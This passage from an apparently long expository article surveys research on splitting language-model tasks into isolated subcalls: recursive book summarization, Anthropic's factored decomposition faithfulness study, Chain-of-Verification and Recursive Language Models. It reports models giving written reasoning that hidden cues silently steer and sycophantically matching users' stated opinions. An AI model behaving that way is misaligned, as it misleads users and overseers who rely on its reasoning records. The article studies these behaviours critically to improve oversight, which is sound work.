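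About ten full-length earlier summaries fit beside a passage, and each was written by a step that had also read about ten earlier summaries. A detail from the first page can therefore reach the last passage, but only if it is kept through about twenty rounds of summarizing in very little space. HCH has no such channel between steps on the same level. Because of this channel, the steps on one level have to run in order, and if the model confuses two characters in passage 12, the summary of passage 13 may repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it. However, a checker can read the earlier summaries in the child's prompt, and they lengthen the prompt only up to the 2,048-token limit.

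The context supplied to the model did not prevent every misreading. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, working from the passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labelers who judged steps higher in the tree could not be expected to catch the mistake, because they were told to compare each summary with its direct input, which already contained the proposal. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original book but decided against it for the time being, partly because the models could read so little. They also doubt that any way of splitting a book would preserve a theme made up of many small hints, each too minor for a chapter summary.

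The training records had a gap of the kind Ought had warned about, because labelers usually worked through the opening passages of a book in one sitting and remembered text that the model never received for the same task. Wu and colleagues list this among their mistakes because the person and the model were not doing quite the same task, though they did not expect it to affect their results.

In the main test, two labelers read each of 40 books, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, close to the average for human-written summaries, and over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Labelers found that many of them read like lists of events, mixed up characters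 or missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the individual steps, because errors from every level accumulate.

### Books the model already knew

GPT-3 might summarize a novel from its training data well by relying more on memory than on the summarization tree. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues tested on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all published too late to be in that data. The sample summaries that OpenAI published alongside the paper cover older works that GPT-3 had trained on, so memory may have contributed to them.

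Wu and colleagues saw how large the problem can be when they also tested their summaries on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They planned to have a second model answer the questions from the summaries alone. But the original GPT-3 got the best results on three of their four measures when given no summary, so they switched to a different question-answering model.

Changing the names in a familiar book didn't stop the model from drawing on what it remembered either. Wu and colleagues renamed many *Harry Potter* characters, and the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name that the altered text no longer used for him. Testing on newer books reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a new book can be related to an older one. *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, one of the 40 test books, is a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, and a labeler noticed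 that the model had included characters from the earlier trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. The six non-fiction books ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues suggest that fiction is harder to summarise, which is plausible, but some of these books also cover people and events that GPT-3 had probably read about, and the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

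The same confound undermines what could have been the paper's most interesting comparison. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues reran the tree with a NarrativeQA question added to every step, much like the prefixed run of the hospital contract. They judged that the resulting summaries correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, against 10 of 100 for summaries written without the question. Nodes given the question may well keep the right details, but they can also recall the answer, as GPT-3 had just done with no summary, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading. Repeating the trial with new books and new questions would show how much did.

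Finding books that models don't already know has since become harder. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported in *BooookScore* that GPT-4 could complete several reference summaries from BookSum, a standard collection of older books, after seeing only their openings. So they bought 100 books published within the previous year and checked that no summaries of them were online. They then had GPT-4 run a similar tree, using written instructions instead of extra training, and compared it with a method that reads the passages in order and updates one running summary.

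Readers marked 353 confusing points in the tree's summaries and 840 in the running ones, though the running summaries contained more detail. This suggests that passing everything forward in condensed form doesn't by itself make a summary easier to follow. It doesn't show that the tree was more accurate, because the readers saw only the summaries, not the books. They would not have marked an error that read smoothly, such as a mistaken marriage proposal.

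### Two partial forms of isolation

| Node | Source text it reads | What else it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, H or H′ | Single facts it looks up | Its question, its subquestions and their answers |
| 2018, X | The whole problem | Its own question |
| 2021, passage step | One passage of about 600 tokens | Earlier summaries from the same level |
| 2021, higher step | None | The summaries below it and earlier ones from its own level |

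The 2018 system keeps the questions apart but lets X read all the data. The 2021 system strictly limits how much of the book each call reads, though neighbouring steps can influence one another. The 2021 arrangement fits the bounded-node claim much better, because no call in the book summariser read more than a person could in a few minutes. A good summary of an unfamiliar book therefore had to come from the combined steps, whereas a correct answer from X need not have. But only a minority of the summaries were good, so the 2021 system is weak evidence that small steps are enough for hard tasks.

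In both systems, people also decided beforehand how to split the work. Ought was still doing this two years later. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a developer finds the failing step and redesigns it by hand. Later recursive systems let the model split the work while it runs. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a general-purpose model writes code that cuts up its input and calls models on the pieces.

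## Anthropic's 2023 comparison of shared and separate contexts

OpenAI's two systems each combined a rule about what a call could read with a training method, a task and a particular way of splitting the work, so it is hard to tell what the rule itself contributed. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, published in 2023 by Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, came closer to isolating the rule's effect. The paper compares three methods of answering the same questions with the same model. Two of them produce the same kind of record, a list of subquestions and answers, and differ mainly in whether the model answers the subquestions in one context or in separate ones.

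The researchers wanted to improve faithfulness, which is how well a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. The bounded-node claim depends on faithfulness, because someone who checks every small step in a record learns little about the final answer if the model reached it some other way.

### Three ways to write out the reasoning

One worked example in the researchers' prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

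With chain of thought, the model reasons in numbered steps before it answers. It writes that LeBron James holds the record, that his wife is Savannah Brinson, and that her maiden name is therefore Brinson. The model then gets a follow-up prompt to choose the single most likely option. The question, the options and the reasoning are all in one context.

Chain-of-thought decomposition also uses one context, but the model has to write its reasoning as pairs of subquestions and answers. Here the subquestions are who holds the record (LeBron James), what his wife's first name is (Savannah) and what Savannah James's maiden name is (Brinson). The model has the original question, the four options and every earlier pair in context when it writes each answer.

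Factored decomposition divides this work among several calls. A decomposing call reads the question and the options and lists three subquestions: which player holds the record, who is the wife of *answer 1*, and what is the maiden name of *answer 2*. The program immediately sends only the first subquestion, because the others depend on earlier answers. It goes to a new context that otherwise contains only fixed instructions and examples. When the answer "LeBron James" comes back, the decomposing call fills in the name, and the program sends "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" to another new context. After all the subquestions are answered, a recomposing call reads the original question, the options, and the subquestions with their answers, and picks an option.

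The calls that answer subquestions are therefore isolated children, in a tree with one layer below the root. According to its instructions, the decomposing call is writing each subquestion for someone who will not see the original problem, so it must not write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher, and it should quote in full any passage the child needs. A child that lacks the context to answer is supposed to reply "Unknown", and its instructions give "What is the dog's name?" as an example of such a question.

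One test question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Both decomposition methods produced the same subquestions about when each band formed and the same answers, 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. Under factored decomposition, the child that answered 2004 had a prompt that mentioned only Paramore, whereas under chain-of-thought decomposition the model wrote 2004 with the comparison and both answer options in its context.

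Anthropic had trained the model with human feedback to be helpful, starting from the same base as Claude 1.3. The model answered 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, 1,200 in total. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that need several facts. The researchers used only the yes/no questions from HotpotQA. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Every method that used worked examples took them from the same 14 questions.

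### What separate contexts cost in accuracy

Accuracy was 86.0% with chain of thought, 85.6% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 81.8% with factored decomposition. With 1,200 questions, each figure has a standard error of about one point. The 0.4-point gap between the first two is therefore negligible, but the 3.8-point drop with separate contexts is probably real.

The same model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning, so using isolated children added only 2.1 points over answering directly. On OpenBookQA, using isolated children scored lower than answering directly, at 85.7% against 88.0%.

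Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the records and found some of the reasons. The decomposing call sometimes wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without more context, then asked it again without making it answerable. Sometimes the answers supported more than one option. For the question "When should you watch out for vampires?", the isolated children answered that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that you should watch out for them during a new moon. The recomposing call chose the option "in dark places" over the option that vampires aren't real. The method with shared context also failed on this question. It established that vampires are fictional, then advised watching out for them at night.

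### Three tests of faithfulness

Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, so the researchers changed something and recorded whether the answer changed. A diagram in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows the logic. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning, while in unfaithful reasoning it also influences the answer directly.

The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each step, including before the first, and asks for an answer each time. Let *A(f)* be the percentage of cases in which the model, after reading a fraction *f* of its reasoning, gives the same answer as it does after reading all of it. The score is the area between that curve and a flat line at 100:

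*score = ∫₀¹ (100 − A(f)) df*

In an invented example, a record has three steps, and the answer already matches in 60% of cases with no reasoning, 80% after one step, 95% after two and 100% after three. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 15. An area of zero would mean that the reasoning never changed the answer.

In the corruption test, a separate call rewrites one step of the record to introduce a mistake. The model then regenerates everything after that step and answers from the altered record. The researchers did this at three random places in each record, and the score is the percentage of answers that changed.

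The bias test measures how much misleading cues change the model's accuracy, averaged across two versions. In one version, the user says that a wrong option seems right to them. In the other, the correct option in every worked example is "A", which might lead the model to favour A. The researchers never saw the model mention either cue in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy comes from an influence that a reader of the record can't see. A cue can distort the reasoning as the model writes it, as well as bypass it.

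The two right-hand columns below come from subtracting neighbouring results.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition | Change with the format | Change with separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 | +0.9 | +8.8 |
| Corruption sensitivity (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 | +19.1 | +4.9 |
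| Accuracy change under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 | −4.7 | +12.4 |

### What the format bought

Most of the gain in corruption sensitivity, 19.1 points out of 24.0, came from having the model write its reasoning as questions and answers within a single context. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer to an explicit subquestion clearly bears on the conclusion, whereas the model can overlook a mistake in its own prose. One corrupted chain of thought included the claim that seeing a full moon turns a person into a werewolf, but two steps later it concluded that nothing special happens, and the model's answer stayed the same. In a corrupted factored record, a child's answer included the claim that spiders don't eat pests, and the final answer to whether spiders can help eggplant farmers changed from yes to no.

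Some of the 19 points may come from the line that usually ends a chain of thought in this experiment, such as "So the answer is C: Brinson". A list of subquestions has no such line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow an explicit answer line at the end of their reasoning instead of recomputing the answer from the steps, which can distort corruption studies. The distortion may be smaller here because Anthropic's researchers let the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including that line. But a chain of thought that recovers from a planted error and restates its old answer will still score as insensitive, partly because of the answer line.

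Chain-of-thought decomposition didn't reduce bias. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 16.6 points if the model answered directly after worked examples, 21.3 points with chain of thought, and 29.1 points with chain-of-thought decomposition. Reasoning at length in a context that contained the suggestion made the model more susceptible to it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues still ranked chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful than plain chain of thought, because they rescaled the three tests to a common range and averaged them. They made no claim about which test matters most. The bias test probably deserves more weight than an average gives it for a checker who worries about hidden influences, and plain chain of thought ranks as more faithful on that test.

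### What separate contexts bought

Giving each subquestion its own context raises truncation sensitivity by 8.8 points, almost all of the total gain, and reduces the loss under a suggested answer from 29.1 points to 9.2. Isolation should have this effect because the user's suggestion reaches a child only if the decomposing call copies it into the subquestion. A subquestion such as "When was the band Paramore formed?" does not contain it.

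The bias result comes almost entirely from the test with a suggested answer. When every example had "A" as its answer, the changes were −1.2 points for chain of thought, −2.8 for chain-of-thought decomposition and +2.1 for factored decomposition, and the researchers suspect that the gain is noise. They also point out that HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions had only two options, so a suggested wrong answer there is the opposite of the right one, which probably skewed the size of the effect.

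A more serious problem is that the two decomposition methods also give the model different instructions. The recomposing call's instructions describe the subanswers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and tell the model to "defer to them on all matters." Chain-of-thought decomposition only asks for the most likely option. A model told to defer to a list of subanswers will change its answer more often when a researcher shortens the list or adds a mistake to it, whether or not the subanswers came from separate contexts. The instruction could also help the model resist the user's suggestion. The right-hand column of the table therefore combines the effects of isolation and of this instruction, in unknown proportions.

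A fourth method could have separated the effect of isolation from that of the deferential instructions. The model would write all its subquestions and subanswers in one shared context, as in chain-of-thought decomposition, and a fresh call with the deferential instructions would then choose the option. If that method lost about 9 points to a suggested answer, the instructions would explain the improvement, and if it lost about 29, isolation would. The researchers didn't run this test. I would guess the loss falls somewhere in between, since in a shared context the suggestion could slant the subanswers before the fresh call defers to them.

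The comparison of corruption scores has a smaller flaw. To plant mistakes in chain-of-thought decomposition, the researchers prompted the model with three examples meant to show a correct answer turned into a wrong one. In the third example, as printed in their appendix, the answer stays correct. If they used that prompt, the model may have left some answers intact, which would make the 28.7% slightly too low.

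Higher sensitivity also does not necessarily mean better reasoning. If bad subanswers mislead the recomposing call, removing them restores the answer the model would have given without them, which raises the truncation score. Factored decomposition got more questions wrong, so some of its extra sensitivity may come from the model faithfully following bad subanswers. The model also did not follow the subanswers very closely. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted records contained errors that should almost certainly change the answer, but even with factored decomposition only 33.6% of answers changed.

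An appendix to the paper suggests that isolation can improve a score by withholding relevant information. The researchers tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with questions in which the user first describes their own opinions. A model that ignored the user would disagree with them about half the time. Factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, again scored best, disagreeing in 14.7% of cases, against 4.7% for chain of thought and 5.2% for chain-of-thought decomposition. But the records show that the model openly reasoned about what the user believed and tried to match it. The researchers think factored decomposition scored better because its subquestions didn't pass on who the user was, so the model lacked the information it needed to please them.

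### Where the original question still gets in

Only the child calls are isolated. The decomposing call receives the original question, presumably with the user's suggestion attached, and writes the subquestions. The instruction to quote passages in full gives it a reason to copy the suggestion into a subquestion. The recomposing call also receives the original question. It can ignore subanswers that don't fit, as in the vampire example, or ignore them all and answer from its own knowledge. The 9.2 points that remain after isolation must come through one of these two calls.

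Every child in factored decomposition would pass the leakage test described earlier, but the final answer might not, because no rule stops the root from using what it has read. In the hospital example, the root hadn't read the contract. Here the whole input is a one-sentence question, which the root has read.

This limits what the experiment can show about bounded nodes. The model answered 79.7% of the questions with no written steps, so the recomposing call could have answered most of them alone. A right answer from the tree is therefore weak evidence that the small steps produced it. The questions also don't test size, because every context in all three methods, apart from the fixed instructions, was short enough for a person to read in a minute or two. The experiment does test, better than the earlier systems did, whether small steps pick up influences from their surroundings. They do,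 and separating them seems to reduce the effect.

### Checking a draft with the draft out of sight

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested separate contexts on a different task, having a model check its own draft. A model asked for politicians born in New York may list Hillary Clinton, yet may correctly answer Chicago when asked separately where she was born. Chain-of-Verification uses this difference in four steps. The model writes a draft, writes questions to test the draft's facts, answers those questions, and writes a final version based on the answers.

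The researchers varied what the model could read during the third step. In the joint version, the questions and answers follow the draft in one prompt. In the two-step version, a new prompt contains all the questions but not the draft. In the factored version, which takes its name from the Anthropic work, each question gets its own prompt. A last version adds calls that each compare one answer with the draft and flag any conflict.

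The researchers used Llama 65B, an open model, without search or other tools. They scored two list tasks by precision, the share of listed items that are right. They scored a third task, short factual questions, with F1, which combines precision with the share of correct items found. For biographies they used FActScore, an automatic estimate of the percentage of stated facts that are true.

| Version | What the model can read while it answers the checking questions | Lists from Wikidata (precision) | Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | Short questions (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
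|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | Draft and all questions | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | All questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | One question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with comparison | One question | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved results on every task. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat its own false claims when it can see them. Answering each question in a separate context made no consistent difference. The two-step version scored higher on one kind of list, and the factored version scored slightly higher on the other. The list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the small gaps are weak evidence.

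The wording of a checking question can also repeat claims from the draft. On the Wikipedia lists, the researchers compared open questions with yes/no questions that state the claim and ask whether it is true. In the joint version both kinds scored 0.15, which makes sense if the model can see the draft anyway. In the factored version, open questions scored 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19. When the researchers tried yes/no questions on ChatGPT, it tended to agree with the claim whether or not the claim was correct.

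On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the correct ones by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The largest gain on biographies, 7.7 points, came from adding calls that compared the draft with the answers. Moving from joint to factored checking had gained 2.9 points. Isolation kept the draft from influencing the answers, but checking the draft against them still required a call that could see both.

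Separate contexts lowered accuracy in Anthropic's experiment but raised it in Chain-of-Verification because the child calls were missing different information. Anthropic's child calls did not see the original question, which is mostly useful, while those in Chain-of-Verification did not see a draft that was mostly wrong. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, whereas the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

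### Newer models

The Anthropic experiment used a single model from early 2023, and its result may not hold for stronger ones. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which summarizes this experiment and a companion study, reports that larger models tended to ignore their written reasoning more often than smaller ones did. A search found no 2025 or 2026 work that runs all three methods on a newer model, though some may exist.

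*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison, though only in part. The researchers rebuilt factored decomposition for two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B and tested it on 100 questions designed to bring out social bias. A typical question describes two women on a conference panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material, though the answer isn't in the text. For each detail in a question, the researchers measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations gave it as a reason. They then computed the correlation between the two, where 1 means the explanations cite details in step with their influence on the answers.

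Factored decomposition raised the correlation from 0.780 to 0.825 and from 0.733 to 0.781 on the two Qwen models, and from 0.622 to 0.717 on Gemma. The direction matches the 2023 result, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. The Qwen models improved slightly and Gemma got worse on a second measure, which is how well the explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. Luo and colleagues didn't test a method that answers subquestions in a shared context, so their results don't show how much of the change came from isolation and how much from format.

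They argue that factored decomposition falls short because the model still sees the full input when it chooses its subquestions. Their remedy applies isolation to the root. The model answers once and explains itself, a second model deletes from the question every detail that the explanation didn't credit, and the first model answers the shortened question in a new context. On the larger Qwen model, this cut the number of details with a strong but unacknowledged influence from 12 to 6, while factored decomposition alone didn't reduce it. Combining the two methods gave the highest correlation on both Qwen models. The remedy relies on the second model to spot and delete the right details, and on the first to give much the same explanation each time. On the smaller Qwen model, which was less consistent, new hidden influences replaced the old ones.

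*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) is a closer modern counterpart to Chain-of-Verification. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Fresh reviewers, which saw only the piece itself, scored an F1 of 28.6%. Reviewers in the original session, which saw the full history of how the piece was made, scored 27.1% on a single review and 21.7% on a second. Fresh reviewers that also received the original request, much like the prefixed run of the hospital contract, scored 23.8%.

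Only the fresh sessions' advantage over the second review held up when Song averaged the runs. The first version of the paper claimed more, but Song withdrew those claims after finding that he couldn't verify the records of one run. The fresh sessions also wrote their reviews in English and the original sessions in Korean, and the scoring program compared their words with a Korean answer key. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that a second review is better done without the history, but almost none to the idea that a fresh reviewer does better than one that has the history.

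Shared weights may explain part of this. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models that checked their own solutions, or those of a model from the same family, leaned towards accepting wrong ones. Stronger families such as Qwen3 gained little from checking themselves, apparently because they already do so while solving. They gained most from a checker of a different family. A new context hides the draft, but the model that made the mistake still answers the checking question.

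Surrounding text can also affect how a model handles a subquestion without giving any hint about the answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares the number of reasoning tokens a model uses, and its accuracy, when a problem is posed alone, beside an unrelated problem, or inside a long input. According to its title, context "silently shortens" the reasoning. If that holds for subcalls, a child call that inherits a long, irrelevant history may reason less about its own question, and a bias test like Anthropic's wouldn't detect this.

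## Recursive Language Models and what the root model sees

In the hospital example, a designer decided in advance that 40 children would each read 5,000 tokens. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the root model makes that decision as it works, by writing code that splits up the text. According to Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's code repository, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026), their first blog post on the idea appeared in October 2025. Their paper followed in December, and the May 2026 version adds deeper recursion and a test on long chains of reasoning.

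### The prompt as a variable

An ordinary call puts the whole prompt into the model's context. An RLM keeps the user's text outside it, as a variable in a running Python session, and lets the model write code that works on the variable. Zhang and colleagues call the session a REPL, short for "read-eval-print loop", because it runs a piece of code, prints the result and waits for the next piece. In outline, the program does this:

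```
context = the user's text        (held in the session)
history = instructions + question + size of context
repeat until there is a final answer:
    code = the root model's reply to history
    run code                     (code may call llm_query on any string)
    add code and the start of its printed output to history
```

On its first turn, the root model has only metadata about the text, such as its length, the lengths of its pieces and a short opening extract. It evidently has the question too, because its first code in the published example runs searches for words from the question. To read any of the text, the root has to print it, and the program truncates long output. The function `llm_query` sends a string to a sub-model and returns the reply as a string, which the root's code can store, search or pass on without printing. The loop ends when the root types an answer or names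 a variable that holds one.

The system can therefore return an answer that no single model has read in full. In one run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers. The root model printed the first five pairs and returned the variable that held the list.

Zhang and colleagues regard the shortened printouts as essential, since they force the root to keep long strings in variables and send them to sub-models. If each turn adds *c* tokens to the history and the model's window holds *K*, the root gets at most *K/c* turns. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so a hypothetical cap of 5,000 tokens a turn would allow 54 full turns. The cap limits how much the root can read in one turn, but the root could still read all of a 131,000-token prompt by printing it in 27 slices.

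### What each call can read

Zhang and colleagues measure recursion by depth. At depth 0 the root model can run code but cannot make subcalls. At depth 1 it can call sub-models, and at greater depths it can also start calls that have sessions and sub-models of their own.

| Call | In its context | Within reach of its code |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Instructions, question, size of the text, its own code, shortened printouts | The whole text and every stored reply |
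| Depth-1 sub-model (`llm_query`) | The one string that the root's code built | Nothing, because it has no session |
| Deeper recursive call (`rlm_query`) | Instructions, the query it received, size of the text it received, its own code, shortened printouts | The text it received |

A depth-1 sub-model is an isolated subcall, but the root model can pass it any string. For example, `llm_query(question + context)` passes the whole task to one sub-model. The only hard limit is the sub-model's context window, which Zhang and colleagues put at around 500,000 characters. Large document collections are many times longer than that, but prompts from the two benchmarks that give the best evidence for subcalls fit within it. One published example is about 77,000 characters long, and another is about 310,000, judging by its number of lines.

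The design guarantees that a child reads only the string passed to it, but the size of that string depends on the code the root writes. The software has an optional logger that saves every turn and subcall, so a checker can see afterwards what each child received. It also has an optional persistent mode, which keeps earlier texts and histories as variables that the new root's code can access when answering the next question.

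A deeper call, made with `rlm_query`, starts a new loop and stores the text it receives as a variable in the child's own session. The child may have access to a million characters but see only a few hundred of them. When the program reaches its depth limit, `rlm_query` falls back to `llm_query`, and the text presumably goes straight into the sub-model's context. The same line of code can therefore produce a child that samples its text or one that reads all of it, depending on the depth at which it runs. The depth limit also prevents the endless regress that Kennaway described.

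### How much text the instructions tell the root to hand over

In the system prompt in the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues tell GPT-5, the root model, not to "be afraid to put a lot of context into" subcalls. They suggest ten documents per subcall and ask it to check whether the data would fit into a few calls. At Ought's pace, a person would need more than six hours to read 500,000 characters, which is 125,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Ten documents from one of the paper's collections would take about four hours.

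The prompts for two other models contain different advice. Without a warning, Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, made thousands of subcalls on basic tasks. Its prompt therefore includes a warning that subcalls are expensive and a recommendation to put about 200,000 characters in each, but the example that follows puts only five lines in a call. Qwen3-8B has a much smaller window, so the recommendation in its prompt is 10,000 to 15,000 characters, or roughly ten minutes' reading. Of the recommended sizes, only this one would suit Ought's fifteen-minute workers, and it was chosen to fit the window rather than to keep the steps small.

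The prompt also contains four sample programs for the root to imitate. In three of them, every child gets the user's question and its own part of the text, as in the prefixed run of the hospital contract. The fourth only asks each child to summarize its section. These children mostly receive the same question about different pieces of text, whereas Hugh's copies in HCH receive different, easier questions.

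Models given this advice made very different numbers of subcalls. On simple tasks GPT-5 made around ten, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. On OOLONG, a benchmark with prompts of 131,000 tokens, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 subcalls in the runs it got right. If the calls divided the prompt evenly without overlap, ten calls would receive about 13,000 tokens each, which a person could read in about 40 minutes. With 500 calls, each would receive about 260 tokens, less than a minute's reading. Real runs skip and repeat text, so these figures are rough, but the same program clearly produces subcalls of very different sizes.

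### What GPT-5's scores can separate

OOLONG gives a model about 3,200 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number, and asks something about the whole list, such as whether questions about abstract concepts outnumber those with numeric answers. The questions have no labels, so each must be judged by its meaning. Zhang and colleagues built OOLONG-Pairs from the same material, with 32,000-token prompts that ask for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a place.

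The table compares ways of running GPT-5 on 50 OOLONG tasks and 20 OOLONG-Pairs tasks. The code agent, a standard design called CodeAct, reads the full prompt and can run Python. The RLM root sends its subcalls to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model.

| Setup | Root reads the full prompt | Subcalls | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | Yes | No | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent | Yes | No | 38.0 | 24.7 |
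| Code agent with subcalls | Yes | Yes | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| RLM, depth 0 | No | No | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | No | Yes | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | No | Yes, some with their own sessions | 58.0 | 76.0 |

(The January 2026 version gives 56.5 for OOLONG at depth 1.)

The four middle rows separate the effect of adding subcalls from the effect of keeping the prompt out of the root model's context. When the root has already read the prompt, subcalls add only 2.0 points on OOLONG and 3.7 on OOLONG-Pairs. When it hasn't, they add 20.0 and 14.1. Keeping the prompt out of the root without adding subcalls lowers the score by 2.0 points on OOLONG and raises it by 19.2 on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, the two changes together add 18 points, though neither helps much alone.

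This is the best evidence in the paper for the bounded-node claim. Code can't determine whether a question is about an abstract concept, and the root hasn't read the questions, so the labels must come from the children or from guesswork. Zhang and colleagues saw roots without subcalls fall back on keyword rules. It is also unlikely that one child did the whole job in a single call, because GPT-5-mini would have had to beat GPT-5, which scored 44.0 when it read the entire prompt. Each child's task can also be small. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder sent its sub-models 100 lines at a time. Reading 100 lines takes about seven minutes, which leaves a worker with fifteen minutes another eight to sort the 100 questions into six categories.

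Several other differences between the rows get in the way of a clean reading:

- Most OOLONG-Pairs answers are very long. In one task 131 users qualify, which makes 8,515 pairs. GPT-5 alone has to type them all, while a program produces them with two nested loops. The code agent scores 24.7 despite reading the whole prompt, so more than half of the rise from 0.1 to 43.9 required neither an isolated root nor subcalls.
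- The code agent can't easily run code on its prompt. Its instructions say that each block of code must include all the data it uses, so the agent would have to retype the text. The gap between the code agent with subcalls and the RLM at depth 1 therefore mixes two effects, a root that doesn't read the text and code that can reach it. A root that reads the prompt and also has it as a variable would separate them, but the paper has no such test.
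- The samples are small. The standard error is up to 7 points for an OOLONG score and up to 11 for an OOLONG-Pairs score. The 2 points that depth 3 adds on OOLONG mean nothing, and the 18 it adds on OOLONG-Pairs are no more than suggestive.
- At depth 3 the root gets a longer prompt and its children get code of their own. The extra points may come from better-equipped children and not from more or smaller steps.

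Cost doesn't explain the gain from subcalls. Depth-1 runs averaged $0.43 on OOLONG, compared with $0.37 at depth 0. On OOLONG-Pairs they were cheaper, at $0.33 compared with $0.69.

The final answer may not come from the children even when they do the work. In the run with 100-line batches, Qwen3-Coder had combined its children's labels into a complete list of pairs by the end of its first turn. It then checked the list, rebuilt it five more times with new subcalls, and typed out its own answer, which was wrong. In another run, on OOLONG, the code for the final count classified at most 1,000 of the 3,182 questions. The root still chose the right one of the three possible answers, so its correct answer is weak evidence that the tree did the task it was set.

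### Where subcalls added little

Zhang and colleagues tested two more benchmarks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions whose answers lie in a few of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. Subcalls raised GPT-5's score by 4.0 points on CodeQA and 3.3 on BrowseComp-Plus. They lowered Qwen3-Coder's score from 66.0 to 56.0 on CodeQA and from 46.0 to 44.7 on BrowseComp-Plus.

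One BrowseComp-Plus run suggests why subcalls matter less on that benchmark. The question asks who won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew, without naming the stew or the town. GPT-5 recalled the hard part of the answer before reading any document, since its first search terms included "Dinengdeng Festival" and "Agoo", the town that hosted the pageant. A search then led to one article, a sub-model found the winner's name in it, and two more subcalls confirmed the name. The subcalls were small and isolated, but the root model could have read the article itself, so its correct answer is little evidence that small steps are enough.

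Deeper recursion didn't consistently help Qwen3-Coder. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes often and which spread when its subcalls also write code. This doesn't explain why its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2 and 68.7 at depth 3.

A group at Apple then asked whether recursion is what makes RLMs work. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran the RLM with and without subcalls on three of the four benchmarks and also tested an alternative. The alternative runs the root's program eight times in parallel, keeps the runs that agree with the most common answer, and picks one of those by a score,

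*s(p) = Len(p) × Σ log(confidence / 100)*,

where *Len(p)* is the number of tokens the model wrote and the sum runs over the confidence, out of 100, that the model reported at each step. The logarithms are zero or negative, so the winning run, the one closest to zero, is one in which the model was confident and brief.

The table gives the number of points that subcalls added in each experiment.

| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues, one run | Alizadeh and colleagues, choice from eight runs |
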